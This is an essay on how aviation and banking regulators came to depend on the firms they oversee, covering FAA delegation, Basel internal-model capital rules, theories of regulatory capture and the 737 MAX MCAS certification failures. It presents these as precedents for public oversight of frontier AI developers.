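# Regulator expertise gaps in finance and aviation as precedents for AI oversight

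## How regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee

Companies in commercial aviation and banking know far more about their own products than the public bodies that oversee them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether a new airliner is safe before airlines may fly it, and bank supervisors must judge whether a bank could absorb its losses. Regulators in both fields have therefore relied on the companies for help. Boeing employees do much of the FAA's checking of Boeing aircraft, and many large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital the rules require them to hold against losses. Both arrangements are old enough, and have gone wrong often enough, to provide considerable evidence about whether a public body can oversee an industry that knows more than it does. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019,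 and supervised banks collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007–09 and again in March 2023.

Aircraft regulators work mainly through certification, a formal finding that a product meets the safety rules before anyone may use it. Bank oversight relies on supervision, in which officials watch a company continuously, can demand private information from it and use their judgement about when to step in. In Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, who wrote a history of American bank supervision, distinguish it from regulation, which is the writing of rules. They say supervision differs in its use of discretion, most of which is exercised in private.

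### Aircraft: who makes the finding

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The company must show by calculation, laboratory test or flight test that the design complies with each applicable rule, and the FAA must find that it does. A federal statute lets the head of the agency delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to a "qualified private person". This allows people outside the FAA, very often the applicant's own employees, to make many of these findings on its behalf. The FAA remains responsible for the result.

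The government was using private examiners by 1927, before the FAA existed, according to the agency's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present system. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began to appoint individual designees, such as engineers who approved technical data for the government. In the 1950s the aircraft industry outgrew the government's engineering staff, and the agency for the first time delegated to organisations rather than individuals, letting makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers certify their own products. Separate schemes for alterations, repairs and airworthiness approvals followed over the next three decades, and the FAA called the resulting system piecemeal.

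The Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme replaced these schemes with a single one. The FAA issued the rule in October 2005, and the programme was in full use four years later. Under an ODA, the manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who do certification work for the FAA. During that work, the law treats them as representatives of the FAA's Administrator, independent of their employer, and the Administrator can withdraw their authority at any time and for any reason. The FAA insisted that this was not self-certification.

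The new programme also changed what FAA staff oversaw. An official can get to know and supervise an individual designee. With an ODA, officials instead approve the organisation's procedures and qualifications and then oversee the unit as one system. This put staff further from the engineering, but the FAA counted the change as a gain in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004), the proposal that preceded the rule, because staff would no longer have to concentrate on monitoring designees one by one.

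The FAA justified this mainly by its workload. It cited official estimates that the work needed to certify a new aircraft had grown fivefold since the late 1950s, and it also had to monitor aircraft in service and write new rules. Products had become more complex, and the FAA acknowledged that it had come to depend more on designees, particularly for new software and computer systems. Some of the knowledge it needed was also hard to obtain. The FAA observed that people in agricultural aviation tend to stay in that field, and little of their knowledge reaches the agency.

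Fourteen of the 36 parties that commented on the proposal opposed it, including two unions whose members include FAA staff. Some commenters thought the agency should spend its money on hiring inspectors. The FAA judged from decades of experience that approvals by designated organisations were as good as its own.

The fivefold estimate came from a 1993 report by the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Aircraft Certification* found that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification activities. FAA staff no longer did such critical work as approving test plans or analyses of hypothetical system failures, and the agency had not given them the training they needed to stay competent in new technologies. The GAO called the FAA's ability to evaluate those technologies questionable. It also found few design-related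 safety problems, which it credited to the manufacturers' technical expertise and commitment to safety. The FAA was therefore already dependent on manufacturers and short of expertise twelve years before the ODA rule, and this evidence suggests that aircraft safety depended in good part on the companies' conduct.

The GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of the American and European systems, reported that the FAA still typically delegates 90% or more of the compliance determinations on a large airliner. The programme was meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk items so that FAA engineers could concentrate on whatever was novel or critical to safety. But the manufacturer's engineers first analyse the risk of every system on the aircraft, and FAA staff then review brief descriptions of the systems those engineers have rated low-risk. The staff can ask for more detail or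 overrule a rating, but only if they notice from a short description that something is wrong.

Civil aviation authorities worldwide run delegation programmes to use what manufacturers' employees know about their products, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. European officials told the GAO that manufacturers there make all the compliance findings themselves, under the oversight of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and officials in Canada and Brazil said they work with industry in similar ways. Since all these regulators delegate, the reason one misses a dangerous design and another catches it must lie in which work each keeps for itself and how well it can check the rest.

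### Banks: who measures the risk

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so losses fall on it first. If a bank funds €100 million of loans with €92 million from depositors and other creditors and €8 million from shareholders, it can lose €8 million before its creditors are in danger. Shareholders have reason to want the bank to hold little capital. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, an American Affairs review of Conti-Brown and Vanatta's book, sets out the standard argument that shareholders collect the gains from risky lending while the government bears much of the loss through deposit insurance and the expectation of rescue. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital. Banks profit from finding ways to obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which is the usual argument for having supervisors as well as rules.

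The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisory authorities that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), set the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988, at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts in the calculation. A €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a weight of 100%, and €4 million at a weight of 50%. Riskier assets should carry higher weights because the bank may lose more on them. But the 1988 accord fixed its weights by broad category, so a loan to a struggling company required no more capital than a loan of the same size to a solid one.

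Regulators can make the risk weights finer by using banks' own estimates of risk. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee first let banks base capital requirements on internal models, their own statistical models of their risks, in 1996. This permission covered the risk of losses on traded assets such as bonds, shares and currencies. Basel II, the revised accord of June 2004, extended the idea to ordinary lending, which is most of what banks do. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default. Banks on the advanced version also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of it the bank would lose. The committee's formula then turns the estimates into a risk weight.

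The capital a bank must hold depends heavily on those estimates. The committee's standard assumptions for a loan to a company are a 45% loss on default and two and a half years to run. Under those assumptions, if a bank estimates the yearly probability of default on a €100 million loan at 1%, the formula gives a risk weight of about 92% and a capital requirement of about €7.4 million. If the bank estimates 0.5% for the same loan, the requirement drops to about €5.6 million.

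The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), the consultation paper for this part of the accord, acknowledged that the approach "relies heavily upon a bank's internal assessment" of its borrowers. The committee gave two reasons for accepting this. Capital requirements based on a bank's own ratings could follow the real sources of loss more closely than fixed categories could, and the prospect of using its own figures would encourage a bank to keep improving its risk management. Banks already had long experience of rating borrowers internally. As a safeguard, a bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own estimates, according to the BIS's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*. One concern, which researchers have since tested, is that a bank may prefer estimates that lower its capital requirements.

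Companies play different roles in the two arrangements. An ODA unit member makes findings in the FAA's name, whereas a bank's modeller acts only for the bank, and the supervisor judges whether the model is good enough to feed into the rule. The motives also differed. The FAA delegated partly because it lacked the people to do the work. The Basel Committee did not list saving staff among its aims, and Basel II increased the number of experts supervisors needed, because they had to approve complicated models for banks that operated in several countries.

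### What a regulator needs

Good rules are not enough for oversight to work. After the financial crisis, Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The Making of Good Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund staff note, that most countries had operated under broadly the same banking standards but had supervised their banks differently. They argued that good supervision requires both the "ability" to supervise and the "will" to act. Adrian, Moretti and colleagues (2023) kept this distinction in *Good Supervision*, written after the bank failures of March 2023. They trace ability to factors such as legal authority and adequate resources, and will to factors such as a clear mandate and independence. They add that a supervisor has to act on sound and complete knowledge of the bank.

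Ability covers several things that can fail separately, and dividing it up gives four requirements of oversight: information, understanding, authority and willingness to act. Imagine an inspectorate that must approve a new passenger ferry. Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold:

- Information: the shipyard never tells the inspectors that the ferry failed a stability test.
- Understanding: the shipyard hands over the test results, and nobody at the inspectorate can see that they point to a risk of capsizing.
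- Authority: the inspectors see the risk, but the law allows them only to write a letter of advice.
- Willingness: the inspectors see the risk and could hold the ferry in port, but they let it sail because the minister wants the route open by summer.

The ferry capsizes in all four cases, and the public learns only that the inspectorate approved it. Much of the argument over real disasters is about which of the four cases applies.

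Two of these failures are easy to confuse. An information gap exists when the company has facts that the regulator has not received, however skilled its staff. An expertise gap is a shortage of people at the regulator who can understand and test what the company tells them. Disclosure rules can get the regulator a test result that the shipyard would otherwise withhold, but they do little good unless the regulator also has engineers who can understand it. An expertise gap tends to widen an information gap, since an inspector who does not understand stability will not know which test to ask about. It can also weaken the regulator's willingness to act. Adrian and colleagues list skilled staff as a foundation of both the ability and the will to act, presumably because an official who is unsure of the analysis will hesitate to overrule a confident company.

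Regulatory capture is different from a lack of information or expertise. A captured regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees rather than those of the public, and it may understand the industry well. Elliott and colleagues treat a relationship with industry that avoids capture as one of the conditions for the will to act, which makes capture a problem of willingness. People often use the word more loosely, for any regulator that ends up accepting what companies propose, but a well-intentioned regulator that lacks facts or experts will do that too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure combined the two problems in a single sentence on the 737 MAX crashes, blaming a lack of transparency at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. The first is an information gap and the second is a failure of willingness, so a reform that fixed one could leave the other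 in place.

A frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, has more staff, money and knowledge of its systems than the public bodies that governments have created to examine those systems. Aviation and bank regulators have worked at the same disadvantage for decades, and investigators have studied their failures in detail, so people concerned with AI look to these two cases as precedents.

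## Theories of what happens when the regulator knows less

The FAA and bank supervisors legally have the final say, but an official who knows less than the company may get little use out of that power. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have offered several explanations, which point to different remedies.

### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It models a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its managers, but the reasoning extends to a regulator and a company that needs its approval. Each side investigates the possible projects and learns either everything about them or nothing. A superior who learns the facts picks the project that suits her best, while one who learns nothing approves whatever the subordinate proposes,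 because their interests partly overlap and choosing blindly might turn out worse.

Suppose a regulator learns the facts about a design decision with probability R, and the company learns them with probability C. The company then decides whenever it knows the facts and the regulator does not, which happens in (1 − R) × C of cases. With C at 0.95, a well-informed regulator and a poorly informed one compare as follows:

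| Share of all cases | R = 0.7 | R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides | 70% | 20% |
| Company decides | 28.5% | 76% |
| Neither side knows the facts, and nothing goes ahead | 1.5% | 4% |
| Company makes a choice the regulator would not have made, if the two want the same thing 80% of the time | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| The same, if they want the same thing 50% of the time | 14.3% | 38% |

Both regulators have identical legal powers. The last two rows show that the harm from a regulator's ignorance depends on how often the regulator and the firm want the same thing. Aircraft manufacturers lose sales when their aircraft crash, whereas bank shareholders can profit from risks that fall partly on the government. Other things being equal, a supervisor who cannot follow a bank's model should therefore expect worse results than an equally ignorant aircraft regulator.

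Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when she has many subordinates to watch or when a decision is urgent. A regulator with a growing workload and fast-changing products to oversee faces both pressures.

The company also has a reason to keep R low. In the model, a subordinate gains from informing his superior only if he would get more from letting her choose than from keeping his own chance of deciding. With C at 0.95, the company would gain from volunteering information only if the regulator's preferred design gave it, on average, more than 95% of the benefit of its own preferred design. A regulator's power to overrule can therefore widen the information gap, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

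Aghion and Tirole also found that a superior may gain from knowing less, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. They note that this does not apply where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with cheating on taxes. In those cases, closer checking improves behaviour. A safety regulator deals with both situations, since some rules are clear and some hazards of a new design are not yet known to anyone.

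For safety regulation, the model's weakest assumption is that an ignorant superior never does worse by approving a proposal than by approving nothing, since a dangerous airliner is far worse than no airliner. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole work through a case in which one project would do harm. The superior then keeps some power even though she knows nothing, because she can refuse everything until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. Certification works this way, because the manufacturer must show that its design complies. But the proof helps only if the superior can check it, and a regulator with an expertise gap often cannot.

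### Drift without bribery

In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the political scientist McCarty (2014) took up the same problem in financial regulation. When the field is complex, an agency with little capacity has to rely on the industry's expertise, and its decisions drift towards what the industry wants, even without bribes or job offers. The drift should be strongest where the products are most complicated and the agency is weakest. McCarty began from the debate after the 2007–09 crisis, in which some reformers wanted to break up large banks or separate investment banking from commercial banking. Such rules are blunt, but a supervisor can enforce them without understanding a bank's internal model.

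Theory is less settled on what happens when an agency hires experts from the industry. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) presents a model in which hiring people from an interest group can reduce the group's influence. The effect depends on the government's own capacity to make policy. An agency that employs a former bank modeller has less need to ask the banks how their models work, even if the modeller shares some of the banks' opinions.

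In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar Kwak (2014) examined how regulators come to hold such opinions sincerely. He used "cultural capture" to mean industry influence that works through shared, unstated assumptions about the world. It relies on regulators' tendency to favour the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially.

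Kwak's evidence for these tendencies comes largely from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars" almost at random, while claiming that the label reflected their results in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money. Kwak's examples from finance are more anecdotal. When staff from the new US consumer protection bureau for finance visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive assumed that one person in the room was from the bureau. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator. An example of lopsided social contact comes from the head of the US derivatives regulator, who said in 2011 that probably more than 90% of the agency's 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

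Expertise matters because officials rely on these cues when they cannot judge an argument themselves. Before the crisis, regulators had to choose between crude capital rules that everyone knew were wrong and statistical models that famous economists supported. An official who could not follow the mathematics could still see who supported each option. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most under the same conditions as McCarty does, when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to devote to it. In terms of the four requirements, the official's lack of understanding leads to a lack of willingness, and the official may not notice either problem.

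Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak accepts that there were plausible arguments for deregulation, so an official who favoured it may have found them convincing. He wrote in the chapter that proof would be impossible in most cases, and he conceded the point to critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The laboratory results make the mechanism believable, but they cannot show that it changed any particular rule.

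### Who works for the regulator

These theories take the regulator's lack of skill as given. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (2014), Bond and Glode try to explain it. They assume that people get something besides pay from working as a regulator, such as the satisfaction of public service, so an agency can pay less than a bank. The discount is the same amount for everyone, which makes it a larger share of the pay of less-skilled people. This explanation does not depend on governments being poor or badly run.

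In their numerical example, skilled workers succeed at a task two-thirds of the time and less-skilled workers one-third of the time, whether they work for a bank or a regulator. A success earns a bank 300, and competition forces banks to pay workers their full expected value, which is 200 for the skilled and 100 for the less skilled. All workers value regulatory work at an extra 50, after allowing for what they might gain from misconduct as bankers, so the agency can hire skilled workers for 150 and less-skilled ones for 50. Skilled workers would cost the agency three times as much but be only twice as productive. With a budget of 300, it could employ two skilled investigators and expect 1.3 successful investigations, or six less-skilled ones and expect two.

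A larger budget would pay for more supervision but would not close this gap, because the agency would spend the money on hiring the least skilled people working in banks. A boom would reduce the number of investigators the agency could afford. If a bank's earnings from a success rose to 450 and nothing else changed, the agency would have to pay each less-skilled investigator 100, and its budget of 300 would cover three of them instead of six. Bond and Glode find that when an agency does have some highly skilled staff, they are the first to leave, both in a boom and when the agency's budget shrinks. Misconduct rises as a result, and supervision would be expected to be weakest when banks are growing fastest.

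In an extended version of the model, junior regulators learn on the job, and those who become highly skilled move to banks mid-career. Banning such moves might backfire, because the prospect of a later bank job helps attract recruits, and without it the agency would have to pay them more.

The result assumes that an agency can add up its employees' skill, so that two weaker investigators do the work of one strong one, as in the example. Bond and Glode acknowledge that they need some substitution of this kind, but it is doubtful for the hardest supervisory work. If only the stronger examiner can find the flaw in an internal model, six weaker ones will miss it too. The agency should then pay for the skilled examiner, because hiring more people at the lower level will not close its expertise gap. The ranking also reverses, making regulators more skilled than bankers, if misconduct in banking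 is worth more than the satisfaction of public service. Bond and Glode suggest that police may similarly be more skilled than criminals.

Many people worry that officials who hope for a job in industry will go easy on future employers, while others think the same hope makes officials better at their work. The economist Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1995 that regulated companies need former regulators' expertise to comply with the rules cheaply, which gives officials a reason to acquire it. Bond and Glode cite research on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which found that those who left were the relatively tough ones. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) found that financial firms' risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, as one would expect if they were hiring for skill. Both effects could operate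 at once, since an official can study a bank's models closely and still avoid offending the bank.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, doubted that a regulator could close its knowledge gap even if it paid enough to hire all the experts it wanted. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), a working paper for the 2010 article *Trust and Technology*, he argued that the FAA could not make informed judgements about new aircraft even with infinite resources, because such judgements require knowledge that people gain only by working closely with the technology.

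Downer's example is the test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The FAA wants to reproduce the worst likely strike, so someone has to decide which part of the engine is most vulnerable and how fast the bird should travel. The FAA chose 200 knots. Critics pointed out that airliners may fly at 250 knots at low altitude, and the FAA replied that a faster bird puts less stress on the fan blade. The pilots' union doubted this reasoning. No rule can settle the matter, which is only one detail of one test on one component.

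The pattern of delegation gives Downer some support. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer, because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or check compliance. Branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated the most, and those responsible for familiar subjects such as aircraft structures delegated the least. But understaffing would also explain part of this pattern, and some of the gap that Downer calls inevitable resulted from choices about money. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees grew by 330% in the FAA's two main branches, while its certification staff grew by 31%, and the GAO found in 1993 that the agency had not trained its existing staff.

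Downer argues that the FAA judges the people who build aircraft because it cannot fully check the aircraft themselves. Officials need to know enough engineering to talk to the designers and learn who is careful, who is honest and whom other engineers respect. He calls this "second-order" regulation and also finds it at Britain's Ministry of Defence, where a regulator said that a single contractor had some groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others that were fit for safety-critical work.

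If Downer is right, some delegation is unavoidable, and a regulator should concentrate on choosing its delegates well and knowing them personally. Downer's reasoning counts against the FAA's move from individual designees to ODA units, since it implies that officials lost some of the personal knowledge that had made delegation defensible. Delegates must also be free to tell the regulator their doubts, which depends on how their employer treats them.

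Trusting engineers works best when their employer also wants a safe product. Downer thinks this is broadly true of aviation, where crashes ruined the reputation of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and helped bring down its maker. But he also points out that a manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new model, and that this commercial pressure almost certainly affects how much risk it accepts. Relying on insiders can also shut out people with different ideas of safety, such as campaigners for smoke hoods and other equipment that helps passengers survive a crash. The argument is also hard to apply to other industries. In a later paper on nuclear power, Downer argued that the ways engineers make airliners reliable are highly specific to aviation.

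### Why the theories need evidence

Downer and Kwak disagree about how close a regulator should be to the industry. Downer's officials learn whom to trust through contact with the industry, but Kwak's officials absorb the industry's point of view through that same contact. Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. The probabilities in the Aghion and Tirole example and the value of 50 that Bond and Glode put on public service are assumptions.

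Any of these theories could explain the same approval. If the FAA accepts a manufacturer's analysis of a new system, its staff may not have known enough to object, the engineer who would have objected may have left for a better salary, or the staff may have admired the company too much to object. They may also have trusted the company's engineers for good reason. More staff would help if the problem was a lack of knowledge, but would do little if it was admiration for the company. To find out which explanation is right, and how often each applies, researchers have to examine what officials knew when they made particular decisions, or compare regulators that differ in pay, staffing or closeness to industry.

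## What the investigations of the 737 MAX certification found

The 737 MAX investigators obtained direct evidence, which the theories lack, from Boeing's internal emails, the FAA's certification files and testimony from people at both organizations.

The FAA certified the first MAX model on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

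### How MCAS worked and how it grew

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which had more efficient engines. The MAX's new engines were larger than those on the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. Near that point, the engine casings produced lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tended to push the nose up further. The control column would have become easier to pull, but the FAA's rules require it to become harder.

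MCAS was meant to restore the normal feel. It worked in three steps:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, the software tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, so that the nose moved down.
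3. The pilot could interrupt this with a switch on the control column. If the sensor was still giving a high reading five seconds later, MCAS started again.

Boeing first intended MCAS for a rare situation, a tightening turn at high speed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review (JATR) was a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The original version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 the two managers who ran the programme approved a redesign. MCAS would now work at low speeds and without the forces of a tight turn, conditions much closer to everyday flying. Because a tail surface has less effect in slower air, the new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees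 each time it activated.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any malfunction. FAA guidance for test flights allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond, and Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would shift it by just over 1 degree in that time. A pilot who took ten seconds would have let the redesigned system move the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees.

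JATR found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part dated back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. It had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That crew landed safely, but the captain did not record the remedy in the maintenance log. The pilots of flight 610 could not have found the remedy under MCAS in their manual either, because Boeing had left the system out.

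### What the FAA knew, and when

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed most of the sequence below from Boeing's emails and meeting records. Several of the people involved were authorized representatives, Boeing employees who acted for the FAA within the company's ODA unit. The last two entries come from an audit by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, as reported in the Seattle Times article *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021).

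| Date | What happened | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing that the committee could find, although at least four authorized representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system, and an authorized representative agreed | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
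| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger, low-speed MCAS, and hours later Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about false sensor readings, and colleagues discounted them | The representative did not pass the concerns on |
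| Summer 2016 | FAA pilots test-flew the MAX, and Boeing briefed other FAA staff | The FAA's test pilots knew of the low-speed version, but Boeing's briefings played down its importance |
| January 2019 | After the first crash, the FAA questioned Boeing in detail about MCAS | FAA engineers began to get a full picture |

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The minutes of the June 2013 meeting record a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

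Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but JATR found that the information was so fragmented, and went to such disconnected groups, that its implications were hard to recognise. The MAX was legally a change to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so many of Boeing's submissions were revisions of documents for the previous model. The description of MCAS was scattered among them. The panel concluded that these documents would not have made FAA specialists aware of the sensor input or the limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the certification plans to cover the low-speed version. It gave the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and kept important assumptions in internal documents.

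The FAA also depended on Boeing to say which changes mattered. The inspector general found that the FAA did not concentrate on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff re-examined Boeing's safety assessment and concluded that it did not explain MCAS well enough for an independent reviewer to fully understand the system.

### Who was doing the checking

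A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that one part of the design meets the rules. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans (32%) to Boeing's ODA unit. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The delegated plans included those for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Other inquiries put the initial share higher. JATR put it at about 40%, and the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which reviewed the FAA's aircraft certification process, put it at 35 of 93 plans. The MAX's high final share was not unusual, as four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

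Such percentages give every plan or activity the same weight, so they don't show whether the FAA kept the important ones for itself. It did keep MCAS at first. The Special Committee found this reassuring, because the FAA handed over the flight controls only after several years of design review. But most of that review took place before March 2016, while MCAS was still a weaker system, and the FAA handed over direct control in the period when it most needed to review MCAS again.

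The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office had 45 staff when JATR examined it, and Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500. Twenty-four of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. They had to make findings on the work the FAA had kept and oversee everything it had delegated, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. Some of the engineers were new and had limited experience of airworthiness work, though the panel could not establish how many. The inspector general later counted 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers.

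The Special Committee counted 1,399 people in Boeing's unit, 1,004 of them in engineering, or about 40 for each FAA engineer in the oversight office. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the office could also call on test pilots and other specialists elsewhere in the FAA. But JATR found very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, on the FAA's certification staff, and the safety of MCAS depended on how pilots would react to it.

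The FAA needed Boeing's authorized representatives to raise problems because it had so few people of its own. JATR found that Boeing's procedures discouraged this. A representative with a problem had to try to solve it inside the ODA unit before involving FAA experts. Representatives could contact those experts directly only with technical questions about how to meet a documented FAA requirement, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The House committee documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to look after the FAA's interests, though it acknowledged that not all four instances broke the FAA's rules. Downer's defence of delegation fails if representatives keep their doubts to themselves.

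Surveys suggest that many people at both Boeing and the FAA were uneasy. In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in February 2020, 43% thought the agency delegated too many certification activities and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. Certification staff were more critical that year: 54% said that delegation was not appropriate, and 56% saw too much outside influence on the agency.

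These figures measure opinions among the people who chose to answer, so they cannot show how often pressure changed a finding or whether it affected MCAS. The FAA surveys also came after two crashes and a year of bad publicity, which may have influenced the answers. Boeing's survey is harder to dismiss because it preceded the crashes and the respondents were answering their own employer. Other evidence supports it. The FAA's oversight office interviewed representatives and made a formal finding about undue pressure, and the inspector general cited cases in which Boeing managers pushed for quick approval "without sufficient time to perform a review".

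### What each inquiry could see

The four main inquiries differed in tone partly because they had different tasks and different evidence.

The FAA commissioned JATR to review the MAX's flight control system, and JATR reported in October 2019. Its FAA members had not worked on the MAX. The panel met for four weeks in total and spent two of them reading compliance documents that Boeing held, so it was the best placed of the four investigations to judge the engineering file. It did not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in briefings, and its recommendations compile members' views that did not need everyone's agreement.

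The Special Committee, made up of five aviation safety experts appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao, reported in January 2020. It described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and its mandate excluded finding fault or evaluating the aircraft and the assumptions behind it. The committee concluded that the FAA had followed its process and chosen an appropriate level of involvement. It based this conclusion largely on briefings from the FAA and Boeing, so it could judge whether they had followed the process but was poorly placed to discover what Boeing had left out.

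The House committee investigated for 18 months, obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen interviews and received information from whistleblowers. Its September 2020 report is the main source for what people inside Boeing knew. The Democratic staff wrote it in prosecutorial language, but the main findings about MCAS come from dated emails and test records. Boeing also confirmed that it had no record of giving the FAA the internal documents that mentioned the ten-second test.

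The inspector general published the last of the four in February 2021. The auditors agreed with the Special Committee that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but unlike the committee, they concluded that weaknesses in that process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and that the ODA system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

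After a separate 20-month investigation, the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee said that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. It also found that after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing had improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### Would more expertise have helped?

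JATR, a panel of people who certify aircraft for a living, judged in hindsight that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It reasoned that if the agency's specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

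The findings can be read as showing that the FAA lacked information or that it lacked engineers. If its specialists would have seen the danger as soon as they had the facts, the agency had enough understanding and lacked only information. But the panel also thought that a staff shortage may have kept FAA specialists out of the work. It wanted the oversight office to have enough experienced engineers that the FAA would never have to choose which findings to keep based on a shortage of staff. More engineers would have had time to ask what the sensor input was and what had changed since 2013. The FAA's test pilots knew about the low-speed version in the summer of 2016, so a colleague who understood its significance could have begun with what they knew.

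Boeing had far more engineers than the FAA and direct access to all the facts, yet it approved the design, which is evidence against blaming a lack of expertise alone. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. When another Boeing engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened on both flights. People at Boeing had raised the right questions, but nobody with the power to change the design acted on them.

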